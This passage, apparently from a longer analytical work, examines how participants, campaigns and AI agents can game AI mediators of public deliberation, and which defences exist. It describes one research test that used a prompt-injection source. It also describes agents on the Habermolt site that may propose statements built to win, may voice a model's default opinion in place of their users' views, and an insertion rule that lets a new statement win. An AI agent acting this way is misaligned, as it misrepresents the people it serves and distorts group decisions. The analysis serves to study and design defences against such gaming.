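### Why the charity groups had little reason to lie

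Parisi and colleagues mention the gaming of AI facilitators as a risk but did not measure strategic behaviour. They acknowledge that participants "faced limited strategic incentives" and often agreed from the start. No participant earned more if a particular charity did well. The 293 groups held 879 discussions, and each discussion allocated about $8 on average.

The payment rule gave participants one motive to misreport their views, which was to overstate their agreement. The researchers told participants that groups with more consensus would have more influence over the final donations. The researchers call the task incentive-compatible. Economists usually apply that term to schemes in which telling the truth is a participant's best choice, whereas this scheme gave people a reason to take the task seriously and to agree.

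Suppose a participant wants to give an orphans' charity 70 per cent, while the other two settle on 40. If she enters 70, the group's average is 50, but its decision counts for less because its members disagree. Entering 40 lowers the average to 40 but makes the decision count for more. Depending on how much weight the extra agreement adds, she may help the orphans more by entering 40 than by entering the 70 she actually wants.

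Something similar may have happened in one of the published transcripts. A participant proposed 70 per cent for an orphans' housing charity, a second wrote a long argument for 40, and the first accepted 40 within about two minutes. She may have found the argument convincing, wanted to avoid a dispute or wanted the group's decision to count for more. We can't tell which from her messages or her final allocation.

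The Habermas Machine sessions covered subjects on which people disagreed, such as immigration, but no decision followed, so participants who misled the machine gained at most a statement more to their liking. The charity groups made a real decision but had little to disagree about. Neither study therefore provides much evidence about how people behave when they disagree strongly and have something to lose.

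In a better test, researchers would use a method from laboratory economics and secretly promise some participants a bonus if their group favoured a particular option. The researchers would then know what those participants wanted, and could compare the reasons they gave with those of participants who were promised no bonus.

### Fabricated comments on net neutrality

Public consultations attract people with much more at stake. The best-documented case of mass manipulation is from 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing its net-neutrality rules, which banned broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful websites. New York Attorney General Letitia James published the results of her office's investigation in a 2021 report, *Fake Comments*.

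The commission received more than 22 million comments, and the investigators concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. Some used invented names, and others used the names of real people without their consent.

About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry funded through a group called Broadband for America. The campaign paid marketing firms to recruit supporters, for example by offering gift cards or entry into a prize draw. The firms largely fabricated people's consent instead and submitted prepared comments in their names. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud.

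Even more fake comments, about 9.3 million, supported the existing rules. A 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million of them using software that generated names and addresses and filed the comments automatically. The investigators could not establish who was behind the remaining 1.6 million.

Jeff Kao, a data scientist who analysed the docket in 2017, found that about 1.3 million comments opposing the rules seemed to come from one template. Software had filled each slot with one of several interchangeable phrases, so few of the comments were identical. This coordinated framing made one set of reasons look like the separate opinions of more than a million people.

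Most of this fraud was impersonation, though, which differs from what Maria did because the people named in the comments often had not participated at all. We also can't infer from the fraud whether people who signed genuine form letters were sincere, since someone who sends a prepared letter may agree with every word of it.

The commission repealed the rules in December 2017. Its leadership had proposed the repeal before asking for comments, so the outcome is weak evidence that the fake comments worked. The case shows that organised groups will submit coordinated reasons in very large numbers, but because no AI mediator was involved, it doesn't show whether one would have given those reasons more influence.

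### AI-assisted emails about gas heaters

By 2025, a campaign could use language models to vary its messages. That June, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, narrowly rejected rules meant to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. Before the vote, the board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the emails came through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI.

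The agency's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders to check that the emails were genuine. At least three people replied that they had not written to the agency and knew nothing about the messages. These replies are grounds for suspicion, but they are too few to show how many of the 20,000 emails were sent without consent. It is also unclear how much of the wording came from a language model and how much from the campaign's staff.

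The effect on the vote is just as uncertain, since the board also heard from businesses and residents in other ways, and some members may have opposed the rules anyway. The emails went to human officials, who could react to the size of the campaign. An AI mediator would process the reasons in the text, so a campaign that impresses politicians by its volume might affect it differently.

For mediators, the important change since 2017 is that varied letters now take little effort to produce. Kao could trace the net-neutrality comments to a template because the same phrases kept recurring in the same order. A language model can write each letter from scratch and give each supposed author a different job, family and tone. The shopkeepers who agreed to write about ambulances would now need only five people willing to send a letter, since a model could write all five.

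### How officials count form letters

American agencies do not treat a consultation as a vote. According to the government's website for submitting comments, a single well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters. Agencies often publish one copy of a form letter and record how many people sent it. British departments commonly identify organised campaigns and report them separately from other responses, so readers can see how much of the support or opposition came from a campaign.

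Counting a thousand identical letters as one argument with a thousand signatures limits, in principle, what a campaign gains by repetition. It also gives organisers a reason to avoid form letters, because a thousand differently worded letters look like a thousand separate contributions. The extra work of varying the letters used to discourage most campaigns, but language models have removed most of that work.

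Officials can respond by judging arguments only on their substance and ignoring how many people make them. That works well for a technical objection, which is equally valid whether one person or a thousand raise it. It works less well when the aim is to discover how widely people share a concern, as is usually the case with AI mediation.

### The UK government's Consult tool

Consult is software that helps British officials analyse the written answers to consultations. The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built it to replace manual analysis by officials or contractors.

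In Consult, a language model first reads the answers to one question and proposes a list of themes, merging those that overlap. Officials review the list and can change it. The model then assigns each answer to the themes that fit it, which lets officials see how many people raised each point and read the original answers. Consult does not write a common position for the respondents, so it is not an AI mediator. But a mediator used for a national consultation would probably need a similar step to make the volume of text manageable.

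The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures and drew more than 2,000 responses. Officials also analysed the responses themselves, and the government reported in 2025 that the two sets of results were nearly identical. It later used the tool to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours.

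Such comparisons measure whether the software sorts texts as officials would. This is the right test of whether it can save them time, but it shows little about manipulation. Suppose a hundred people respond to a consultation on the cycle lane with differently worded letters about ambulances, all from one campaign. An official and an accurate model would both file the letters under emergency access and count a hundred people worried about ambulances, so the comparison would show perfect agreement.

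Consult's theme-sorting steps also do not establish whether the writer of each response acted independently, so officials who want to treat a campaign separately have to identify it themselves. This may be harder if they mainly see themes and totals, because a shared phrase or an implausible run of similar anecdotes is easier to notice when reading the letters one after another. But a tool that puts similar letters side by side could make a campaign easier to spot. The comparison with officials' own results did not test either possibility.

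### AI representatives on Habermolt

So far, people or their campaigns have written the text, with or without help from AI. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Team member Michiel Bakker also worked on the Habermas Machine. At the time of the report, the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

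An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It checks the open deliberations at intervals she chooses and joins those it judges its notes sufficient for. It writes an opinion in her name and ranks the candidate statements. It can also read everyone else's opinions and propose a statement of its own. The Schulze method then picks a winner, which can change whenever an agent joins or someone edits a contribution.

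Users can also direct their agents to a particular deliberation and answer questions about that topic first. Either way, they can correct anything an agent has written for them, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

Low and colleagues' results bear on whether an agent's text reflects its user at all, though the study did not test whether users tell their agents the truth. The researchers scored how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, with 1 meaning identical texts. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words.

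The comparison is inconclusive, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the users who took the trouble to do one may have had more distinctive views. But agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar (0.747) as those from the site's own agents. The researchers suspect that the agents often express the opinion a language model tends to produce on a subject instead of their users' views.

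If so, delegation can look like coordinated framing. Dozens of people who have never met may appear to give the same reason in nearly the same words because their agents filled the gaps in their notes in the same way. It would be a mistake for a mediator to count this as widespread support, or for an organiser to treat it as a conspiracy.

Only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised one. When someone does revise an opinion, the site cannot distinguish a correction of the agent's misunderstanding from a change of mind. It would also be unable to detect that she had replaced a sincere reason with one she thought would work better.

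### What delegation does to the cost of a strategic reason

In the Habermas Machine, a participant who wants to mislead has to write a new text for every question, and must do so before seeing what anyone else wrote. Delegating to an agent could remove both obstacles. On Habermolt, an edit to an agent's memory affects every deliberation it joins afterwards. Maria could tell her agent once that she objects to government fines because they hurt the poor, and it might repeat this for months in discussions she never sees.

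A participant could also use her own agent, since the site accepts agents with any model and any instructions. She could have it read the opinions already submitted, estimate which reasons would appeal to the most participants and present her case in those terms. Setting this up would take a few minutes, and the agent would do the work that made strategic writing difficult for the laboratory participants. Low and colleagues do not report anyone doing this.

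The team did consider a related conflict of interest. Agents both write and rank statements, so an agent might propose a statement designed to win instead of one that represents its user. To see whether this harmed the results, the team compared the site's winning statements with those from nine other methods across ten deliberations. Two language models judged which statements better represented each agent's user, and both rated the site's method highest. One preferred its statements to those of a simple one-step summary in 62 per cent of clear verdicts, and the other did so in 93 per cent.

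This is reassuring about ordinary agents, but the test could not have detected an insincere user. The judges compared each statement with the agent's opinion and its notes on the user. If Maria had given her agent a false reason, a statement that repeated it would have counted as representing her well. The agents were also following the site's normal instructions, so the comparison does not show how the method performs when some agents try to win by any means.

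The site's counting procedure creates an opportunity for gaming that doesn't depend on the reasons people give. When an agent proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until that agent reconsiders. Low and colleagues call this starting position unbiased, but it can strongly favor the new statement in a divided group.

Suppose one agent has ranked four statements A, B, C, D and another has ranked them D, C, B, A. A third agent proposes statement N and ranks it first. The site inserts N in the middle of the other two rankings, which become A, B, N, C, D and D, C, N, B, A. The second and third agents' rankings now place N above A, so N beats A by 2–1. N also beats B, C and D by 2–1. It becomes the group's statement although neither of the first two agents has assessed it.

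The other agents can move N down the next time they are active. But the team found only one ranking on record for each agent in each deliberation, which suggests agents seldom revisit their rankings. The person who started a deliberation can also close it at any time. If they closed it soon after N arrived, the provisional rankings would decide the result.

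## Proposed defences and the evidence for them

Habermolt's operators could remove the last of these weaknesses by leaving a new statement out of an agent's ranking until the agent has assessed it. False reasons are harder to deal with, because nobody can verify what Maria thinks about compulsory voting. Researchers have proposed rewarding honest texts, combining preferences in ways that limit the effect of exaggeration, screening texts before a model combines them, and letting participants check the result. Participants have voted on the Habermas Machine's statements in real sessions, but much of the evidence for the other proposals comes from proofs and from experiments on web search, peer grading and model training.

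### Rewarding texts that agree with others

Peer prediction scores a report by how well it predicts other people's reports, so it can work where nobody can check the answer. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, used it to protect AI search from manipulative web pages. Their system, Truthful Text Summarization, offers inclusion in the answer as the reward for honesty. It works in four steps:

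1. To judge one page, a language model summarises other pages and splits the summary into single claims, such as "The Louvre is open on Tuesdays". The page's author therefore has no say in which claims the system uses to judge it.
2. A model records whether each page supports each claim, contradicts it or takes no stance.
3. The system gives the page a score for how often it agrees with each other page, after subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance.
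4. It drops pages that score below a threshold and writes a new summary from the rest.

To estimate chance agreement, the system compares one page's stance on a claim with another page's stance on a different claim. Suppose half the claims are true, and two honest authors each judge 80 per cent of them correctly. They agree on the same claim 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and on different claims 50 per cent of the time, so each earns the difference, 0.18, from the other. Two authors who contradict every claim always agree, whether on the same claim or on different ones, so they earn nothing.

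Jiang and colleagues tested the system on about 2,400 questions from two collections. For each question, a language model wrote four accurate sources, one correct but very short source, one deceptive source and one with a prompt injection. A judge model then checked each summary against the known answer.

| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
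| Model told to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Summary rebuilt from claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

These gains are large, but part of the improvement presumably comes from removing the prompt injection, which an organiser could find in other ways. The questions also had correct answers, and no person wrote any of the sources in the main test.

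The team also added four sources that contradicted every claim. A simpler method based on majority agreement rewarded this bloc, while the new system gave its members scores near zero. The shopkeepers who agreed to write about ambulances would instead support some claims and deny others, following a shared script.

Suppose five shopkeepers follow a script that supports half the claims and denies half, regardless of the truth, and ten honest residents have the 80 per cent accuracy described above. Each shopkeeper earns 0.5 from each of the other four and, on average, nothing from the residents, for a mean score of 0.14. Each resident earns 0.18 from each of the other nine, for a mean of 0.12. Both groups clear the team's threshold of 0.06, so the filter removes nobody. Raising the threshold to 0.13 would tend to remove the residents and keep the shopkeepers.

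The proof that sources do best by being honest assumes that they make their errors independently, which rules out this case. Jiang and colleagues note that near-identical sources break the assumption and recommend removing duplicates first, but the shopkeepers can get around this by using different words. Excluding a source's own text when listing the claims doesn't help much either, because its allies' texts can still add the claim about ambulances.

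### Why shared values look like corroboration

Many statements in a consultation have no correct answer. If eight people think that convenience matters more than quiet and two think the opposite, agreement among the eight shows that they share a value, but the scoring rule would treat it as corroboration. If the two disagree with the eight on every claim, and the eight support half the claims, each of the two would score about −0.39, and the filter would remove them for honestly reporting what they value.

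Jiang and colleagues accept that if ten sources agree and one contradicts them, their method has no basis for favouring the one. They suggest giving more weight to reputable sources. That may suit web search, where the choice might be between an official website and a blog, but in a public deliberation it would give some citizens more influence than others.

They also point out that the system does not penalise a page for making a unique claim that contradicts nobody, which could in principle protect Maria's unusual reason for opposing compulsory voting. However, a source's expected score is proportional to the share of claims it takes a stance on. If an honest resident wrote only about her unusual reason and took a stance on one claim in five, her score from each fully informative peer would fall from 0.18 to 0.036, below the threshold. She could raise it by adding common reasons she does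 not consider important.

The incentive argument also assumes that an author values inclusion equally whatever the text says. This is reasonable for a website that wants visitors, but Maria wants a particular policy, so she may prefer a statement that includes her false point about the poor to one that includes her real point about uninterested voters.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, address a related problem, which is that people and models start with different beliefs. In their version, a separate model called the expert predicts one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The second participant earns

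log P(first answer, given second answer) − log P(first answer).

If reading Ana's answer doubles the probability that the expert assigns to Ben's, Ana earns log 2, or about 0.69. When everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if the rest are honest.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, provided that the pools of participants and experts are large and represent the same population. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, neither differences in belief nor the information in one answer can change a probability by more than a factor of about 2.7. Under their formula, about 1,300 participants and as many experts would be enough to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence. Smaller pools might also work, but the proof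 offers little assurance to a group of five, or to one with a coordinated bloc, whose members are not independent draws from the population.

The method has had encouraging results with language models. A model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made less truthful recovered most of its lost truthfulness after retraining with rewards from an expert model of only 0.135 billion parameters. The tests measured truthfulness against known answers, so they don't show whether the method would make people give their real reasons for a political opinion.

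### Scoring a text against a fact

Textual scoring rules compare what someone wrote with a known answer. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies them to students' reviews of one another's homework, with an instructor's review as the known answer. A language model turns the instructor's reviews into a list of points, such as whether a proof's base case is correct. It then records whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or does not mention it, and a numerical rule scores the result.

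The numerical rule is "proper", meaning that a student maximises her expected score by reporting what she believes. Suppose 70 per cent of proofs have a correct base case, and a student has not checked this one. Silence counts as a report of 70 per cent. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, her expected score is 0.79 if she stays silent and 0.70 if she asserts that the base case is correct. Bluffing lowers her expected score by 0.09. Simply asking a language model to grade the review gives no such guarantee, and Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fabricated comments could raise the expected score. They adjust the rule so that its scores resemble those an instructor would give, while honest reporting still gives the highest expected score.

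An organiser could use a rule of this kind for some claims in a consultation. Ambulance records could show whether vehicles get stuck on the shopping street, and the shopkeepers who said so would lose points if the claim were false. But if ambulances do get stuck there, a shopkeeper who cares only about his deliveries would earn full marks for saying so, because the rule rewards accuracy about the street and cannot reveal why he made the claim. Maria's claim that fines hurt the poor may also be true, whatever her reason for making it.

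Where no record exists, an organiser might treat the other participants' texts as the correct answer. A bloc could then determine that answer through its own texts, and people who share a value would confirm one another's judgements without having checked anything.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, sets out a partial safeguard for paid advice. An adviser's text may influence the decision, but it should not influence the verdict that determines the adviser's own payment. In his analysis, honesty survives if

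γ > D + 2Lε,

where γ is how much more an honest adviser expects to earn than a dishonest one, and D is what the adviser could gain by swaying the decision. L measures how much payment depends on the verdict, and ε measures how far the adviser's own text can still shift that verdict.

For example, if honesty earns an extra £10, L is £40 and ε is 0.05, the adviser stays honest only if swaying the decision is worth less than £6. A shopkeeper who fears losing £1,000 in trade would still lie. Raising the payments cannot make up for a verdict that the shopkeeper can influence too easily, because it raises L along with γ. Della Penna says that the safeguard does not solve the problems of collusion or identity, and the five shopkeepers could still supply the verdicts on one another.

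### The price of strategy-proof preference learning

Participants may also be able to game a mediator's training data. The Habermas Machine's reward model learned from people's rankings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar case, in which labelers choose between pairs of outputs. A learning method infers from these choices how much each labeler values each feature of an output, then searches for the output with the highest total value.

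One of their examples has two labelers and two options. The first labeler values only feature 1, and the second values only feature 2. Option A offers 0.5 of each feature, and option B offers 0.75 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as she likes feature 1, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Her own value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

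Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeler can destroy almost all the value that one existing method would otherwise deliver. She does this by exaggerating her interest in a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. A participant who gives a strategic reason does something similar, although labelers give choices without explaining them.

Full protection also reduces the value a method can guarantee. The team proves that any strategy-proof method with k labelers can, in the worst case, deliver no more than 1/k of the best possible total value. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a method nobody can game must either follow one labeler or choose from a fixed pair of options. Because the bound describes the worst case, it provides little information about the loss in an ordinary one.

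The team's compromise takes the median of the labelers' estimated weights for each feature. Suppose five people's weights for parking are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The average is 4 and the median is 3. If the person whose weight is 10 claims 100, the average rises to 22 but the median stays at 3. If the person whose weight is 2 claims 50, the median moves to 4, which is further from what she wants. The method also allows for uncertainty in each estimate by choosing the output that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

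This gives approximate protection, and labelers gain less from lying as each one supplies more comparisons. But the median ignores how strongly people feel, so it can miss the option with the highest total value. The guaranteed limit on this loss has two parts. One halves when the number of labelers quadruples. The other grows with the number of labelers, and if the group doubles, each labeler must supply four times as many comparisons to offset the increase.

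The guarantee also requires that the system can vary each feature independently. This isn't possible on a narrow shopping street, where a wider cycle lane leaves less room for parking. The definition of strategy-proofness covers only one labeler who lies while the others' data stay fixed, so it doesn't rule out gains for a group that coordinates.

Tessler and colleagues suggest milder changes to the count in a Habermas Machine. The reward model could pass on several possible rankings for each person, each with a probability, instead of a single best guess. The count could also use robust methods, which limit the effect of outliers and errors. These changes should help when the model misreads a few people. However, Maria's text is not an outlier, and if enough people coordinate, the honest participants may become the outliers.

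Instead of testing a system for profitable lies, designers can build the incentive for honesty into its mathematical structure, as An and Du describe in their review of learned auctions. This restricts what the system can do, and the guarantee holds only in the settings the designers modelled.

### One thousand people at tables of ten

Tessler and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a way to extend mediation to large groups. In their example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and a mediator seeks common ground at each table. The tables' statements are then combined in ten clusters of ten, and the ten resulting statements are combined into one. Residents can inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking one text against 1,000 opinions.

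If a simple majority decides at each level, a bloc needs six of the ten clusters, six tables in each of those clusters and six people at each of those tables. That makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people. If they sit in the right places, these people, less than 22 per cent of the participants, can control the result even if the other 784 all disagree with them.

If the same 216 people are seated at random instead, the chance that they hold six or more seats at a given table is about 0.9 per cent. They can expect to win about one of the 36 tables they need. Seating people by neighbourhood, employer or time of arrival could unintentionally restore their advantage.

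The same arithmetic works against honest minorities. If 400 of the 1,000 residents hold a view and are seated at random, they can expect to win 16 or 17 tables, but their chance of winning any particular cluster is only about one in 400, so their view would almost certainly disappear from the final result. The Habermas Machine doesn't use simple majority at each step, and its statements gave minority opinions roughly proportional weight in groups of five, but that may not hold after three rounds of combination.

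Random seating could even help coordinated framing. If only 50 people follow a script about ambulances, random seating puts at least one of them at about 40 of the tables, and with 216 people the figure is about 91. If each table's statement mentions every concern raised there, the mediator at the next level would receive dozens of statements mentioning ambulances from tables that had no contact with one another. The people raising the concern would seem more independent than they did in the original letters. The software could guard against this by passing up the number of people who raised each concern, so that a concern raised by one person at each of 40 tables is counted as coming from 40 people, not 40 tables.

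### Merging duplicates

Software can merge texts that say nearly the same thing before a mediator combines them. This would counter the effect of repetition that Schuster and colleagues found. Jiang and colleagues recommend the same step to keep near-copies from distorting their scores.

Merging similar texts assumes that they have a common origin, which is often false because people who live on the same street have the same problems. If 300 parents independently write that a crossing is dangerous, software that keeps only one text discards important evidence of how many people share the concern. Habermolt's agents would cause the same difficulty because their opinions are similar.

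The method is also likely to penalise the wrong people, because it would merge the texts of sincere people who signed a form letter but miss a campaign that varied every letter. If the organiser lowers the similarity threshold for merging to catch the campaign, the method will also merge more independent letters.

A better arrangement would merge repeated arguments and record how many people made each one. The mediator would receive the argument about the crossing once, with a note that 300 people made it. American agencies often treat form letters in much the same way. This prevents repetition from filling the model's input, but the count still includes anyone who coordinated, so the organiser has to decide how much weight to give it.

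### Detecting insincerity and asking follow-up questions

Tessler and colleagues call for research into ways to detect insincere input. When most participants are honest, even a fairly good detector can flag more honest people than strategic ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants give strategic reasons, and a detector catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 40 strategic participants and 95 honest ones, so about 70 per cent of those flagged would be honest. These rates are invented, and may be optimistic for a detector that has only the text.

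Follow-up questions can provide information missing from a participant's first text. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a mediator could ask for clarification when the reward model is very unsure how someone would rank the statements. They intend this to help people the model might misread, but a well-chosen question could also test a participant's stated reason.

A mediator could ask Maria whether she would accept compulsory voting if people on low incomes were exempt from fines. If she says yes, she risks helping to enact the policy she opposes. If she says no, she reveals that the burden on the poor does not decide the matter for her. Giving a false reason becomes risky because she has to accept what follows from it. Elster expected a public audience to discipline speakers in the same way.

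She could still answer that she has other objections, or ask a chatbot for a noncommittal reply. An honest person might also say no, because many people have several reasons for one opinion. The answer should therefore change how the statement describes her view, but not count as proof that she lied. A mediator would do better to ask everyone follow-up questions, because if only unclear texts prompted them, participants could write vaguely to get a second chance to make their case.

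For factual claims, Tessler and colleagues propose a side discussion in which participants challenge one another's facts, similar to Community Notes on the social network X. The mediator would then show the group the notes that people with different views accept. An ambulance driver could see the shopkeepers' claim there and answer it.

### Tracing a sentence to its sources

Traceability lets participants ask where a sentence in the group statement came from. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) gives the most detailed plan. Software would split the statement into short clauses and score how closely each one matches each contribution. It would then remove the likely sources and generate the clause again to see whether it changes. A participant could learn, for example, that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced a clause, and see a confidence estimate for that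 finding.

Tracing should expose a sentence that came from no participant, or a concern that the statement attributes to the group when only one person raised it. It would help less against the shopkeepers, since even a perfect trace would lead back to five real people who did write about ambulances. If the software removes their texts one at a time, the ambulance clause will probably survive each removal because four similar texts remain, so none of the five will seem to matter. Removing all five together would reveal their influence, but someone would first have to suspect that they belong together.

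Zaghouani would also let participants challenge clauses that misrepresent them. Everyone would get at least three challenges per round, and members of smaller opinion groups would get more. The formula is 3 + 2(1 − p), where p is the group's share of participants, so someone in a group with 60 per cent would get 3.8 and someone in a group with 10 per cent would get 4.8. The plan also gives extra weight to minority views and to critiques that participants flag as important. These rules would protect people whom summaries tend to leave out, but they would also reward anyone who can pass as a member of a small group. The paper proposes a design that others could build and test, so it does not measure either effect.

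### Correcting the model's reading

Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants how the reward model predicts they will rank the statements, so that they can correct its mistakes. This would help people who write badly or in a second language and reduce the advantage of fluent writers.

A correction tool would also give a strategic participant direct control over her predicted ballot. In the earlier cycle-lane example, the shopkeepers had to guess what wording would lead the model to place the lane last. With the tool, they could read the drafts and move the lane to the bottom themselves. The simulated election would become an ordinary election with more candidates, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply to it in full.

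That may be a good exchange, because tactical ranking is risky for people who don't know how others will vote, and it doesn't require anyone to put false reasons into the statement. But the tool should show each person only her own predicted ranking. If it showed everyone's, the shopkeepers would know when their plan was safe.

### A final vote

A vote on the finished statement is the simplest protection. If participants decide only whether to adopt the statement, majority voting is strategy-proof. It would stop the 216 people in the hierarchical example if all 1,000 participants can vote at the end and the other 784 dislike the result.

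The vote needs a sensible fallback in case participants reject the statement. If rejection means that the organiser receives nothing, participants may accept a distorted text because they have already given up an evening for it. A vote is also a weak test of whether the statement represents participants' reasons accurately. For example, opponents of compulsory voting may approve a statement that reaches their conclusion even if it gives the wrong reasons.

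Participants could vote on each sentence separately. Dietrich and List's results suggest that this would make misreporting harder, but that the approved sentences might contradict one another. In a more modest version, people would approve the statement and then mark which of its reasons they hold. Maria might still mark the false reason, but honest participants could easily show that they don't hold it.

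Zaghouani goes further and requires human ratification with a right of veto. A veto held by the group as a whole would work like the vote just described. Austen-Smith and Feddersen's case against unanimity rules is a reason for caution about giving each participant a veto.

### How much to reveal

People are entitled to know how a mediator treats their words, and Tessler and colleagues argue that clear explanations would help build trust in it. But the same knowledge helps people who want to game the mediator. For example, a traceability tool that shows a participant what her contribution influenced also shows her which of her reasons worked.

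Organisers can avoid much of the conflict between transparency and preventing gaming by releasing information in stages. They can publish the question, the model and the counting rule in advance, because participants need these to judge whether the process is fair. They can release other people's texts, predicted rankings and the traces once nobody can change a contribution. Auditors could then check everything, and participants could not use the later material to game that session. Secrecy is a poor defence because it would hide distortion by the operator, and regular users could still learn to game the mediator by trial and error.

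This defence works less well for a neighbourhood association that uses the same mediator every month, because members can use last month's traces to predict this month's. If the group wants to be able to check the result, it may have to accept some gaming. But its members know one another, so they may ask a shopkeeper to explain a sudden concern about ambulances.

### Random selection and identity checks

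Organisers can also limit gaming by selecting participants at random. Tessler and colleagues note that well-resourced groups can dominate consultations because they have more time and coordinate better. Random selection removes much of that advantage.

Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, of whom 500 belong to a campaign. If a consultation is open to everyone, and all 500 campaign members and 500 other people respond, the campaign supplies half the texts. If the organiser instead invites 10,000 residents at random, about 50 of them will be campaign members. Even if 60 per cent of those members accept and only 10 per cent of the other invitees do, the campaign will have about 30 of the 1,025 participants, or 3 per cent.

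Random selection does not stop someone like Maria, who acts alone and is as likely to be invited as anyone else. It also turns away people who want to be heard, which conflicts with the hope that AI mediation could include everyone. An organiser could combine random selection with open participation by letting anyone submit arguments while a random sample ranks the candidate statements and casts the final votes. A campaign could then present its reasons to the sample but could not add its own voters.

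All of these counts depend on each participant being a real person who takes part once. Identity checks would have stopped most of the fake comments on net neutrality, and without such checks one person could fill several seats at the virtual tables. They do not stop real people, such as the five shopkeepers, from coordinating. They can also exclude residents who lack documents, and make others less frank for fear that someone will link their names to their opinions. An organiser can reduce that fear by having a separate body check identities and issue each person a single-use code, so that whoever runs the mediator receives the texts without the names.
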